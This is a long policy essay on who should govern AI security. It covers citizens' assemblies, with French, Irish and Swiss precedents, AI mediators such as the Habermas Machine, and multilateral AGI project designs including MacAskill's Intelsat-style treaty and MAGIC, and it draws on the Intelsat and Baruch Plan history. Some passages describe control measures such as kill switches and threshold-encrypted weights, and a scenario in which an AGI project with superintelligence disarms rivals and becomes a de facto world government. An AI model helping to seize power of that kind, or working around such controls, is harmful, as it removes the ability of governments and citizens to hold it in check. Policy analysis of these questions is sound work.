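Experts know more than other people about how likely an attack is without centralized security, and perhaps about how likely centralized security is to be abused. They have no special authority on how bad each outcome would be, which depends on whether someone would rather risk losing a city or living under a security authority that nobody can remove. With invented chances of 4 percent for an attack and 8 percent for abuse, centralized security is better only if the attack would be more than twice as bad as the abuse. An assembly could decide how many times worse one harm is than the other, and officials could apply that ratio as the technical estimates changed. Citizens could then make a useful decision now, while nobody knows whether AI favors attackers or defenders.

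Secrecy is a harder problem. Vetting members takes months and biases the lottery by removing people with foreign relatives or old convictions. The assembly could instead appoint two or three vetted investigators to read the secret material and answer members' questions, but members would have to trust them, much as METR's readers must trust METR. Many of the relevant facts aren't secret, though. Members can learn without seeing an exploit that the US government switched off an American model worldwide, or that Europe's cybersecurity agency waited months for access.

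People can learn enough about a technical subject to change their minds. Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology* describes a controlled experiment in which participants studied the use of AI in refugee placement, welfare-to-work programs and parole, and afterwards supported it more. The Swiss members also became more favorable to AI. Support for a pause might therefore fall below the 63 percent in Austin's poll if the public deliberated. People may worry less once they understand the technology, or they may adopt the attitude of the experts who explain it, many of whom build AI. An assembly on AI security should hear from people who distrust the frontrunner as well as from people who work for it.

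### What became of the French and Irish recommendations

Supporters of AI assemblies often cite France and Ireland. In April 2019, President Emmanuel Macron promised to send the proposals of a Citizens' Convention on Climate "without filter" to a referendum, to parliament or straight into regulation. The convention's 150 members had to find fair ways to cut French emissions by at least 40 percent from their 1990 level by 2030. In June 2020 they delivered 149 proposals, and Macron immediately rejected three, including a tax on dividends. The environmental news site Reporterre later counted that the government had adopted only about 10 percent of the proposals unchanged and altered or weakened another 37 percent. The government claimed a far higher adoption rate, largely because it included partially adopted proposals. The members gave its response an average grade of 3.3 out of 10.

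In July 2016, Ireland's parliament asked 99 citizens and a judge to consider several subjects, including the constitutional ban on abortion. It promised only that a parliamentary committee would examine their report and that the government would respond to each recommendation and give a date for any referendum it accepted. In April 2017, 64 percent of the members who voted supported allowing abortion without restriction as to reasons. In May 2018, 66 percent of voters repealed the ban, and a new abortion law followed in December.

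| | French climate convention | Irish assembly on abortion |
|---|---|---|
| Promise beforehand | Proposals passed on "without filter" | An answer to each recommendation |
| From promise to first working session | 5 months | 4 months |
| From first session to final vote | 9 months | 5 months |
| From final vote to main law | 14 months | 20 months |
| Total | 28 months | 29 months |
| Result | Climate law with many proposals weakened or missing | Constitutional change and a law |

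The smaller promise worked better, probably because the Irish government could keep it. The Irish question was also much narrower. Politicians can't quietly weaken the repeal of one constitutional clause as easily as a package of 149 measures. The referendum then gave the result a force that no assembly has by itself. On this evidence, an AI assembly should choose between a few prepared alternatives instead of writing a long list as the Swiss one did.

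Ireland's method doesn't always succeed. Another assembly recommended constitutional changes on gender equality in 2021. The government put its own version to voters as two amendments in March 2024, and they rejected both by more than two to one.

Ireland has also been slow to start an assembly on AI. A parliamentary committee recommended one in its first interim report, according to SCL's *Irish Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence publishes First Interim Report*. Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows that the committee repeated the recommendation in June 2026, when its vice chair was still urging the government to act.

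### AI as a mediator

In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind tested whether AI could do part of the facilitator's job, using a system they named the Habermas Machine after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Members of small groups in Britain each wrote an opinion on a public question. A language model drafted several statements meant to express what the group had in common, a second model predicted how each member would rank them, and the system selected the draft with the best predicted support. Members then criticized that draft, and the system revised it.

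Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time. They also found the machine's statements clearer and fairer, and the revised versions incorporated criticisms from the minority, according to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026). The human mediators were ordinary participants, not professionals, so the experiment doesn't show that AI can replace a good facilitator. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) suggests that a human facilitator could edit the machine's drafts, or that AI could question participants individually before they meet.

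Later work has found some limits to using AI in deliberation. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* also describes a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI facilitated it, especially if they were skeptical of AI. An assembly on AI security that used an AI mediator could lose these skeptics, whose doubts it most needs to hear. OpenAI compared automated and human methods of turning its participants' comments into rules. In one conversation about indirect signs of suicidal intent, a researcher inferred what participants would want, which the automated method missed.

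AI doesn't save the participants much time either. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that an AI mediator can combine thousands of opinions quickly, but people still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. It proposes that each person send an AI delegate to deliberate instead. That would be faster, but the people themselves would hear no evidence and have no reason to change their minds, which defeats much of the purpose of an assembly. Even instant deliberation would have shortened the Irish process only from 29 months to 24.

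The stronger argument for AI is that it could open deliberation to far more people than the tens or hundreds who fit in a hall (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). The danger is that whoever controls the summaries gains a lot of influence. *Agora* (2026) cites concerns about bias, misrepresentation and an "excessive concentration of interpretive power." An investigation by The Economist, cited by Landemore, found that 25 frontier models often expressed more extreme values than average respondents in 88 countries.

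These concerns are much more serious when the question is how much power AI companies should have. If a frontrunner's model summarized citizens' views of the frontrunner, few people would trust the summary, even if it was fair. The organizers could run an open model themselves, publish the original comments, and have people check the summary against a random sample of them. A simpler option is to deliberate without AI, as the Swiss members did. In *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Citizens' Assemblies*, McKinney maps eleven uses of AI over the course of an assembly and advises caution. Using AI for translation and scheduling is probably safe enough, but using it to draft the recommendations is riskier.

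### Deliberation for the whole world

National assemblies can't speak for the people in other countries who depend on the same models. Connected by Data, a British group that campaigns for a public voice on data and AI, set out five templates for global deliberation:

- a panel of citizens that reviews the results of AI summits and scientific reports;
- an independent global assembly on AI;
- local dialogues in many countries that share their results;
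- an online process that uses technology to collect and combine views;
- AI questions added to deliberations that other organizers already plan.

The review panel and the added questions would be the quickest, because they use existing events. A global assembly would have the best claim to speak for humanity, but it would need translators, money and a way to select members at random in countries without reliable population lists. Connected by Data is also the interim secretariat for the Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign to give citizen deliberation a place in the UN's Global Dialogue. The campaign published recommendations for the next Dialogue in July 2026. Even if the UN accepted them, the results would go to a forum that can't bind anyone.

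Landemore proposes a process that starts fast and then slows down. AI companies would first use their chatbots to consult hundreds of millions of users, which could produce a draft constitution for AI within months. Online groups of people would then test and correct the draft. Slower national assemblies, and finally a global one, could amend or replace it. If AI advanced too fast for the later stages, there would still be a draft. But the companies would run the first stage, and Landemore acknowledges that it would exclude many people and have limited legitimacy. Her plan also carries some risk of the hardening Pierson describes, since later assemblies would have to argue against a text that companies and governments had already begun to use.

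In September 2026, Landemore and Tang's *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* proposed a more specific role for a global citizens' assembly, as a witness to whether rivals in the AI race are slowing down. The paper argues that the race resembles a stag hunt, in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, while any one of them can leave to catch a hare. Everyone prefers the stag, so a hunter leaves only if he expects the others to leave. On this view, companies and countries would slow down if they had good evidence that their rivals were doing the same, without a world government to make them. Embedded evaluators can supply some of that evidence, but a rival government won't trust evaluators whom the companies invited. The paper argues that the assembly would be more credible because it would be independent of both companies and governments.

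The stag hunt comparison holds only if a company gains less by racing than by cooperating when the others cooperate. If automated research gives the first company a lead that nobody can close, that company may prefer to race even when it trusts everyone else, which turns the situation back into a prisoner's dilemma. It is also unclear why the Chinese or US government would believe 100 randomly chosen people who can't inspect a data center themselves. The assembly could make sound inspections more credible, but it couldn't replace them.

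### An assembly ready to meet

The University of Edinburgh recommended a permanent British assembly on AI after a one-day event with 99 participants (*Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*). Permanent assemblies on other subjects already exist. In the German-speaking part of Belgium, a council of 24 citizens has chosen topics and called assemblies of up to 50 people since 2019. The regional parliament must debate their recommendations and give reasons if it rejects any. An essay in the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance* discusses another permanent assembly, in Paris.

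None of these was designed for emergencies, but a country could adapt the idea. It could draw 300 people by lot each year, train them over two weekends, and summon 100 of them when needed. The organizers would keep the briefing material up to date. They would also keep the names private until the summons, so that lobbyists would have less time to reach the members. The durations below are assumptions.

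| Step | New assembly | Standing panel |
|---|---|---|
| Draw and invite members | 12 weeks | 1 week |
| Prepare balanced evidence | 8 weeks | 2 weeks |
| Hear evidence, deliberate and vote | 12 weeks | 4 weeks |
| Publish the report | 6 weeks | 1 week |
| Government answers | No deadline | 4 weeks |
| Total | 38 weeks, plus the wait for an answer | 12 weeks |

DemocracyNext suggests that deliberation can slow decisions down "just enough" to make them legitimate and safe. For many AI security choices, a twelve-week delay would do that. In the hospital example, however, detection would take 3 months and making the result binding would take 11. Even with a standing panel, the whole process would take about 17 months, and the default becomes hard to change after 15. The panel's decision would take effect in time only if a law obliged the government to respond and a regulator already had the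 power to carry out the result.

A panel considering a rule on publishing a model's weights would have to meet while the model was still in training, early enough for the legislature to adopt its recommendation.

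## A multilateral project to build AGI

If several governments jointly owned or oversaw the development of AGI, choices about its use would need their agreement from the start, whereas a legislature or a citizens' panel has to influence an AI developer from outside. For example, nobody could publish the model's weights until the member governments had voted on it. But the governments would first have to agree to develop AGI in a single project, and that agreement would settle much of the security choice before any vote.

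### "Intelsat for AGI"

MacAskill, who proposed the one-month convention, has also written the most concrete design for a multilateral AGI project. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) models the project on Intelsat, which built the first global system of communications satellites. He expects many of his details to be wrong and has become more hesitant about the idea since he first wrote the design, partly because ordinary commercial incentives might be enough to make AI safe.

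The project would have nine founding members. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany supply essential parts of the chip industry. MacAskill leaves out Taiwan to make China more likely to join later, even though Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips. Other countries could buy voting shares, and companies could buy non-voting ones. He admits that this founding group is unjust to most of the world's population, but thinks it may be the only way to get the United States to give other countries any say.

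The project would hire one or more private companies, perhaps Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to do the technical work, and would pay for training runs 3 to 10 times larger than they would otherwise attempt. This would bring AGI sooner, which MacAskill accepts because a project far ahead of its rivals could slow down at dangerous moments. Members would allow training runs above 10²⁷ operations outside the project only if the project approved them and inspectors could confirm that the model would not meaningfully automate AI research.

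Half of the data centers would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and every founding government could use the kill switches built into them. The project would also encrypt the model's weights so that decrypting them required six of the nine founders. One known method hides the key as the point where a curve crosses an axis and gives each government a different point on the curve. If it takes six points to determine the curve, any six governments can calculate the key, while five learn nothing about it.

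Encryption protects stored weights, but a data center has to decrypt them to run the model. Once six founders had agreed to decryption, a working copy could be in the United States, and only the kill switches would stop the US government from keeping it. MacAskill doubts that the United States would accept the switches. In a milder version, each founder could own some of the chips and be able to destroy only its own. Even that looks a long way off after September, when the White House wanted American reviewers to see new models before British ones.

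Countries outside the project would be "in good standing" if they verifiably stayed under the training limit and did not attack members. They would get cheap but restricted access to the models, trade in AI products, promises that members would not use AI against their sovereignty, and 10 percent of the equity. Half of that equity would be divided equally among the countries and half in proportion to population. If 190 countries qualified and the project paid out $1 trillion a year, Kenya would receive about $11 per person and Tuvalu, with around 10,000 people, more than $26,000 per person. Countries not in good standing would lose all AI-related trade.

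MacAskill also wants to avoid locking in major decisions early, so the treaty would be interim. Members would have to replace it within five years of achieving AGI or by 2045, whichever came first.

### Who could pass or block a decision

The United States would hold 52 percent of the equity, the other eight founders 15 percent between them, countries in good standing 10 percent, and later buyers 23 percent. Votes would be proportional to equity. Most questions would need only a simple majority, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. These decisions include which company builds the AI, what limits apply to its values, when to deploy a model, when to release its weights, and whether to amend the treaty.

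The table assumes that the other eight founders hold equal shares, that countries buy all of the last 23 percent, and that every share carries a vote.

| In favor | Votes | Founders | Ordinary decision | Major decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States alone | 52% | 1 of 9 | Passes | Fails |
| United States and all other founders | 67% | 9 of 9 | Passes | Passes |
| United States and seven other founders | 65.1% | 8 of 9 | Passes | Fails |
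| United States, five other founders and all later buyers | 84.4% | 6 of 9 | Passes | Passes |
| United States and all later buyers | 75% | 1 of 9 | Passes | Fails |
| Everyone except the United States | 48% | 8 of 9 | Fails | Fails |

If all nine founders voted for a major decision, it would pass by only a third of a percentage point. If the Netherlands dropped out, the other eight would need votes from non-founders. Any four founders could block a major decision, even though four of the smaller ones would together hold only 7.5 percent of the votes.

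That power comes entirely from the requirement that six founders agree, but MacAskill's draft treaty omits that requirement, perhaps by oversight. The draft also doesn't limit how much of the remaining 23 percent one country can buy. If China bought all of it, the United States and China would together have 75 percent and could decide everything over the objections of the other eight founders.

Companies' purchases could even give the United States a two-thirds majority by itself. If companies bought the whole 23 percent and the treaty counted only voting shares, the United States would hold 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5 percent. Allied governments should therefore worry less about their percentages than about getting the founders' requirement into the treaty.

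They should also check which decisions count as major. Forethought describes the core idea as giving allies influence over a few decisions while the United States runs the project day to day. Members would need a two-thirds vote to adopt a safety policy for development, but starting a particular training run is not among the major decisions, even if that run might produce superintelligence.

### What happened to Intelsat

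MacAskill and Rose Hadshar trace the precedent in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). Two days after the Soviet Union put the first man in space in April 1961, President Kennedy asked his aides how the United States could win the space race. One answer was a global satellite network, since American communications satellites were more advanced than Soviet ones. The telephone company AT&T already planned its own system, but that system would probably have served the profitable routes between rich countries, while the US government wanted to reach developing countries before communism spread there.

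In 1962 Congress set up a private company, COMSAT, to build the network with other nations. Telecommunications carriers held half of its shares and the public the other half. In August 1964 the United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements that created Intelsat, with COMSAT as its manager. Each country's votes depended on its expected use of the system, estimated from international telephone traffic. The estimate also counted long-distance domestic calls, such as those to Hawaii, which raised the American share.

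That share began at about 60 percent and could not fall below 50.5 percent. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5 percentage points from other members, so the United States had to win over at least some Europeans. For some of these decisions, including those on budgets and contracts, the requirement dropped to 8.5 points after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5, so Europe could delay these decisions but not block them forever. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

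European governments had considered threatening to build a rival system, but they lacked the technology. By joining Intelsat, they got satellite service, a return on their investment, free access to its inventions and technical data, and the right to own their ground stations. Their companies could win contracts if they competed on price and quality. The governments also got a promise that everyone would renegotiate the terms later.

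The United States kept that promise. Talks on the definitive agreements began in February 1969, and the agreements took effect in February 1973, about three years after the date set in the interim agreements. They capped the American share at 40 percent, moved management from COMSAT to Intelsat itself by 1979, and gave members a procedure for setting up separate regional systems. Intelsat had already covered every inhabited continent in time to broadcast the 1969 moon landing.

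This is the best evidence that a temporary arrangement can loosen a leader's control. But both sides expected the American lead to shrink. The United States gave up later influence, which it thought it would lose anyway, in exchange for control over the early choices it cared about most, such as which type of satellite to use.

### Where satellites are a poor guide

A country that leads in AGI may expect its lead to grow, because AGI can help build its own successor. Forethought concedes that the United States might then be less willing to trade away later influence. The allies' position could also be weaker by the time renegotiation is due.

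AGI would also have far greater military value than Intelsat's satellites. Intelsat could stay mostly commercial because armed forces built separate satellite systems for their secrets. Governments can't separate the uses of AI as easily, because the same model can plan a cyberattack and help a hospital. Stealing the model weights would also give a spy the finished product, whereas someone who copied Intelsat's designs still had to launch a satellite.

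Rivals would also matter more to an AGI project than they did to Intelsat. The Soviet Union launched a competing network, Intersputnik, in 1971, but it stayed small and did Intelsat no harm. An AGI project could not ignore a rival that was careless about safety, even a small one.

The allies are stronger in one respect than they were in 1964, when the United States needed their ground stations and radio frequencies but not their technology. It now depends on chipmaking machines from the Dutch company ASML and on chip factories in Taiwan. That dependence could get allies better terms, though MacAskill and Hadshar note that unequal bargaining power in the 1960s was part of why Intelsat came together so quickly.

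### Rival designs

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, go much further than MacAskill. MAGIC would be the only institution in the world legally allowed to train advanced AI, and member countries would ban all other training runs above about 10²⁴ operations. MAGIC would start with models no more capable than existing ones and make them provably safe before building anything stronger. Its scientists would undergo background checks and work in separate groups on hardware with no internet connection. The paper suggests locating MAGIC in a neutral country such as Singapore.

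Hausenloy and colleagues admit that one laboratory could be worse at safety research than many with different approaches, and suggest a network of fewer than ten laboratories. MAGIC would also have to keep lowering the limit as algorithms improved. They leave political feasibility aside, which is a large omission for a plan that would outlaw the main business of several of the world's most valuable companies.

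Other designs are named after CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva that European governments fund together. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage proposes merging the leading AI efforts into one secure and transparent project. *Building CERN for AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations, is a European plan for trustworthy AI that responds to a call from Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission president. CERN is a reassuring model for sharing costs, but it publishes its science openly, which a project with dangerous model weights couldn't do.

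Middle powers could also build a project without the United States or China. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, argue that these countries otherwise have to choose between depending on foreign AI and falling behind. Europe's long wait for Mythos, some months after the blueprint appeared, was an example of that dependence. Under the blueprint, members would pool chips, data and researchers, and share the costs and licences. According to the paper, 87 of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China.

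The figure for researchers is less impressive than it looks, because it includes people who left their home countries decades ago. The figures for chips are worse. In October 2025, the clusters the blueprint counts had the equivalent of 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips in the United States and 79,000 in the other six G7 countries combined. Abecassis and colleagues expect a leading cluster to cost about $21 billion by 2028, but cite other forecasts of hundreds of billions. According to Xinhua, von der Leyen said in November 2026 that Europe planned seven large AI computing centers for about €30 billion. OpenAI's Stargate project alone had announced spending of more than $100 billion a year.

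The middle powers would also have to buy most of their chips from American companies. Leicht, in *The Moonshot*, complains that nobody who wants to reach the frontier has explained how to protect such a project from both American coercion and voters' anger. He still wants the idea discussed, but more seriously. Even a project that stayed behind the frontier might give hospitals and banks a system that no foreign government could switch off. It would also add an independent developer instead of removing one, so it fits pluralistic security better than MAGIC or MacAskill's project.

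Under Bostrom's 2025 open global investment model, private companies would keep developing AGI, and people, pension funds and governments around the world would buy their shares. The model needs no new international organization. A company could sell shares with 1, 10 or 1,000 votes each, and perhaps limit any one country to 20 percent. The host government would still regulate safety but would promise not to seize the company. To back that promise, data centers could be built to shut down unless enough foreign governments kept sending them coded messages.

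Bostrom answers the charge that this favors the rich by comparing worldwide share ownership with a project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else. He estimates that share ownership has a Gini coefficient of 0.90 to 0.92, where 0 means everyone owns the same amount and 1 means one person owns everything. The American project would be more unequal, at about 0.96, because Americans are only 4.2 percent of the world's population.

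The comparison is fair financially, but owning shares doesn't guarantee access to the product. When the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, it made no exception for investors, so foreign shareholders would have been barred too.

| Design | Owners | Members | Monopoly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat for AGI | Governments and private investors, with 52% for the US | Nine founders, then other buyers | Yes, above 10²⁷ operations, with exceptions |
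| MAGIC | Member governments | Ideally every country | Yes, above about 10²⁴ operations |
| Middle-power partnership | Member governments | Countries other than the US and China | No |
| Open global investment | Shareholders | Anyone who can buy shares | Optional |

### The Baruch Plan

The United States once offered to put a technology it alone possessed under international control. In March 1946, a committee that included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer delivered the Acheson-Lilienthal report to the State Department. *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026) explains that the committee considered inspections too weak to stop the spread of atomic weapons. It proposed instead that an international Atomic Development Authority control all uranium and thorium, from the mine onward. Any mine outside the Authority's control would break the rules, whatever its stated purpose, so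 inspectors would not have to judge intentions. Once the system worked, the United States would give up its bombs.

President Truman sent the financier Bernard Baruch to present a version of the plan to the United Nations on June 14. "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead," Baruch said (quoted in Williams, 2005, Carnegie Endowment). He added swift punishment for violators that no country could veto. The original report had relied more on transparency and cooperation, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory.

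The Soviet Union wanted the order reversed, with atomic weapons banned and existing ones destroyed before international controls began. Under the American plan, it would have had to admit inspectors and give up its own program while the United States still had the only bombs. The Soviet proposal would have required the Americans to disarm without knowing whether Stalin was secretly building a bomb. At the end of 1946, ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the American plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The argument continued until the Soviet test of August 1949 ended the monopoly that the plan depended on.

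China would be in a similar position if it were invited to join MacAskill's project. It could buy shares but would have no founder's vote, and it would have to stop its own frontier training. It also has more reason to wait than Stalin had, because he was three years from a bomb, while Chinese developers are probably only months behind American ones.

A coalition of allies should be easier, as Intelsat was, but the early atomic age offers a discouraging precedent for allies too. In the Quebec Agreement of 1943, the United States promised not to use atomic weapons against others without British consent. In August 1946, a year after the war ended, Congress cut off most nuclear cooperation with Britain, whose scientists had helped build the bomb. In January 1948 the British gave up their veto. It had been worth little once the United States no longer needed Britain's help, and a Dutch vote in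 an AGI project could lose its value in the same way.

The attempts at nuclear control between 1944 and 1951 give some grounds for hope. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) studied them and found that radical schemes can win broad support. Lessons quoted in BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* say it helps to have a spectacularly disruptive technology and a sense of crisis in international affairs. AI may soon meet both conditions. The Baruch Plan also met them but failed, so they seem to be enough to get a plan proposed but not adopted.

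*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) found no clear case of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. It still argues that an international monopoly deserves consideration, because a monopoly would need less invasive monitoring than regulating many national projects would. After the Baruch Plan failed, governments settled for narrower measures, including the founding of the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957. The essay on the failed plan concludes that for AI, too, partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a single monopoly.

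### Whether a monopoly leaves anything to decide

A project with a monopoly on AGI is already a form of centralized security. Suppose nine governments set one up so that the world could later choose between a few guardians and many. By the time they voted, they would have closed or restricted the independent developers that pluralistic security needs. Bringing those developers back would require two-thirds of the votes, and the United States could block it. The project may therefore commit the world to centralized security before the vote takes place.

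According to Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a very large intelligence explosion could turn the first AGI project into a de facto world government. The project's board would decide what values to give the AI. If the AI then quickly built superintelligence, the project might be able to disarm other countries, block rival projects and claim resources in space. Sharing that power afterward would be voluntary. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* tentatively concludes that merging Western projects would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, though the paper calls the question very uncertain.

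One reply is that a monopoly may emerge anyway. If one company automates its research well before the others, or the US government takes over the leading developers, control by nine governments with a vote each would be better than control by one government or one chief executive. This argument is good if a decisive lead is coming, but weaker if open models stay close behind closed ones, because the project would then create a monopoly that competition might have prevented.

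A narrower monopoly might avoid part of the problem. In Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, MacAskill proposes that the project have a monopoly only on large training runs aimed at automating AI research or chip design, or at other potentially catastrophic technologies such as engineered pathogens. Companies could build all other AI, and governments would pay for the most helpful kinds, such as AI that forecasts events or helps people negotiate. Hospitals could still choose among several suppliers for their defenses.

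The line would be hard to draw, as a reader of that article pointed out, because a model that is good at repairing hospital software is probably also good at writing code for AI research. MacAskill responds to such doubts by pointing to financial fraud, which is illegal even though no law can list all its forms. Only a handful of companies can afford such large runs, so supervisors could watch each one closely. This should catch a company that deliberately breaks the rule, but it would do less about a general-purpose model that turned out to be good at AI research without anyone intending it.

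The interim treaty is the reply most directly concerned with keeping the choice open. MacAskill expects people to design a better permanent system later, for much the same reasons he would delay his convention. He would also fix each country's share of the votes, because a government might otherwise create digital citizens to gain votes and take control.

An expiry date protects the choice only if it comes early enough. The five years would start when an expert committee declared that AI could do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people, which is a high bar. At the recent rate METR measured, the length of tasks AI can finish would double 15 times in five years. If the intelligence explosion had happened by then, ending the ban on outside training would hardly help anyone catch up.

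MacAskill's draft doesn't address what happens if members fail to agree on new terms. Intelsat's interim agreements stayed in force until the definitive ones replaced them. If the old AGI treaty also stayed in force, the United States could keep its 52 percent by refusing every alternative. If the monopoly lapsed instead, the United States would have a reason to compromise, but a rival that expected to win an open race might try to make the talks fail.

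A review clause could require members to vote again before the project took the dangerous step of training a system meant to automate AI research. The project's monopoly would end unless six founders and a majority of the countries in good standing renewed it. Until then, the project could pay to keep two or three independent developers working just under the limit, so that members who preferred pluralistic security still had a workable alternative to vote for. This would be expensive and somewhat less safe, and the US government would probably resist giving outsiders that much say.

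### How long it would take to set up

| Project | Proposal or first commitment | Founding agreement | Time | First working system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERN | December 1949 | July 1953 | 3 years 7 months | 1957 |
| Intelsat | May 1961 | August 1964 | 3 years 3 months | April 1965 |
| Airbus | September 1967 | December 1970 | 3 years 3 months | First flight in October 1972 |
| ITER (fusion reactor) | November 1985 | November 2006 | 21 years | Still under construction |

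At Intelsat's pace, an AGI project proposed in December 2026 would have its founding agreement in March 2030. If only the two years between Congress's satellite law and the interim agreements are counted, the date would be December 2028, still later than the AI Futures Project's latest date for a superhuman researcher. Taylor and Tan's *AI Multilateralism* allows 36 months for a small coalition of middle powers to share AI infrastructure, and its first pilots would cover matters such as green energy trade, not AGI.

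Governments could move faster if they wanted to. The interim agreements took effect on the day they opened for signature, and the United States joined without a Senate vote. COMSAT had ordered the first satellite before anyone signed. An AGI project could likewise hire a company that already had a frontier model, so the members would need to agree only on money, votes and security. If Washington pushed for it, they might reach agreement in less than a year.

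Private companies are a bigger obstacle now than they were in the 1960s. In 1962, AT&T had research and plans but no global satellite network for Congress to take away. Today's AI developers have working models, enormous numbers of customers and, in Anthropic's case, public shareholders. They are already using AI to build its successors. Member governments would have to buy these companies, restrict their main business or pay them enough to cooperate.

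MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost about $1 trillion by the end of the decade. If founders paid in proportion to their equity, one such run would cost the United States $520 billion and the other eight founders a combined $150 billion.

The smaller founders can begin before the United States joins. In MacAskill's plan, a group of democracies forms a coalition and then negotiates with the United States, much as European countries bargained as a bloc over Intelsat. The eight could agree in 2027 on what they would ask for and what they would withhold, starting with ASML's machines while the United States still needs them.
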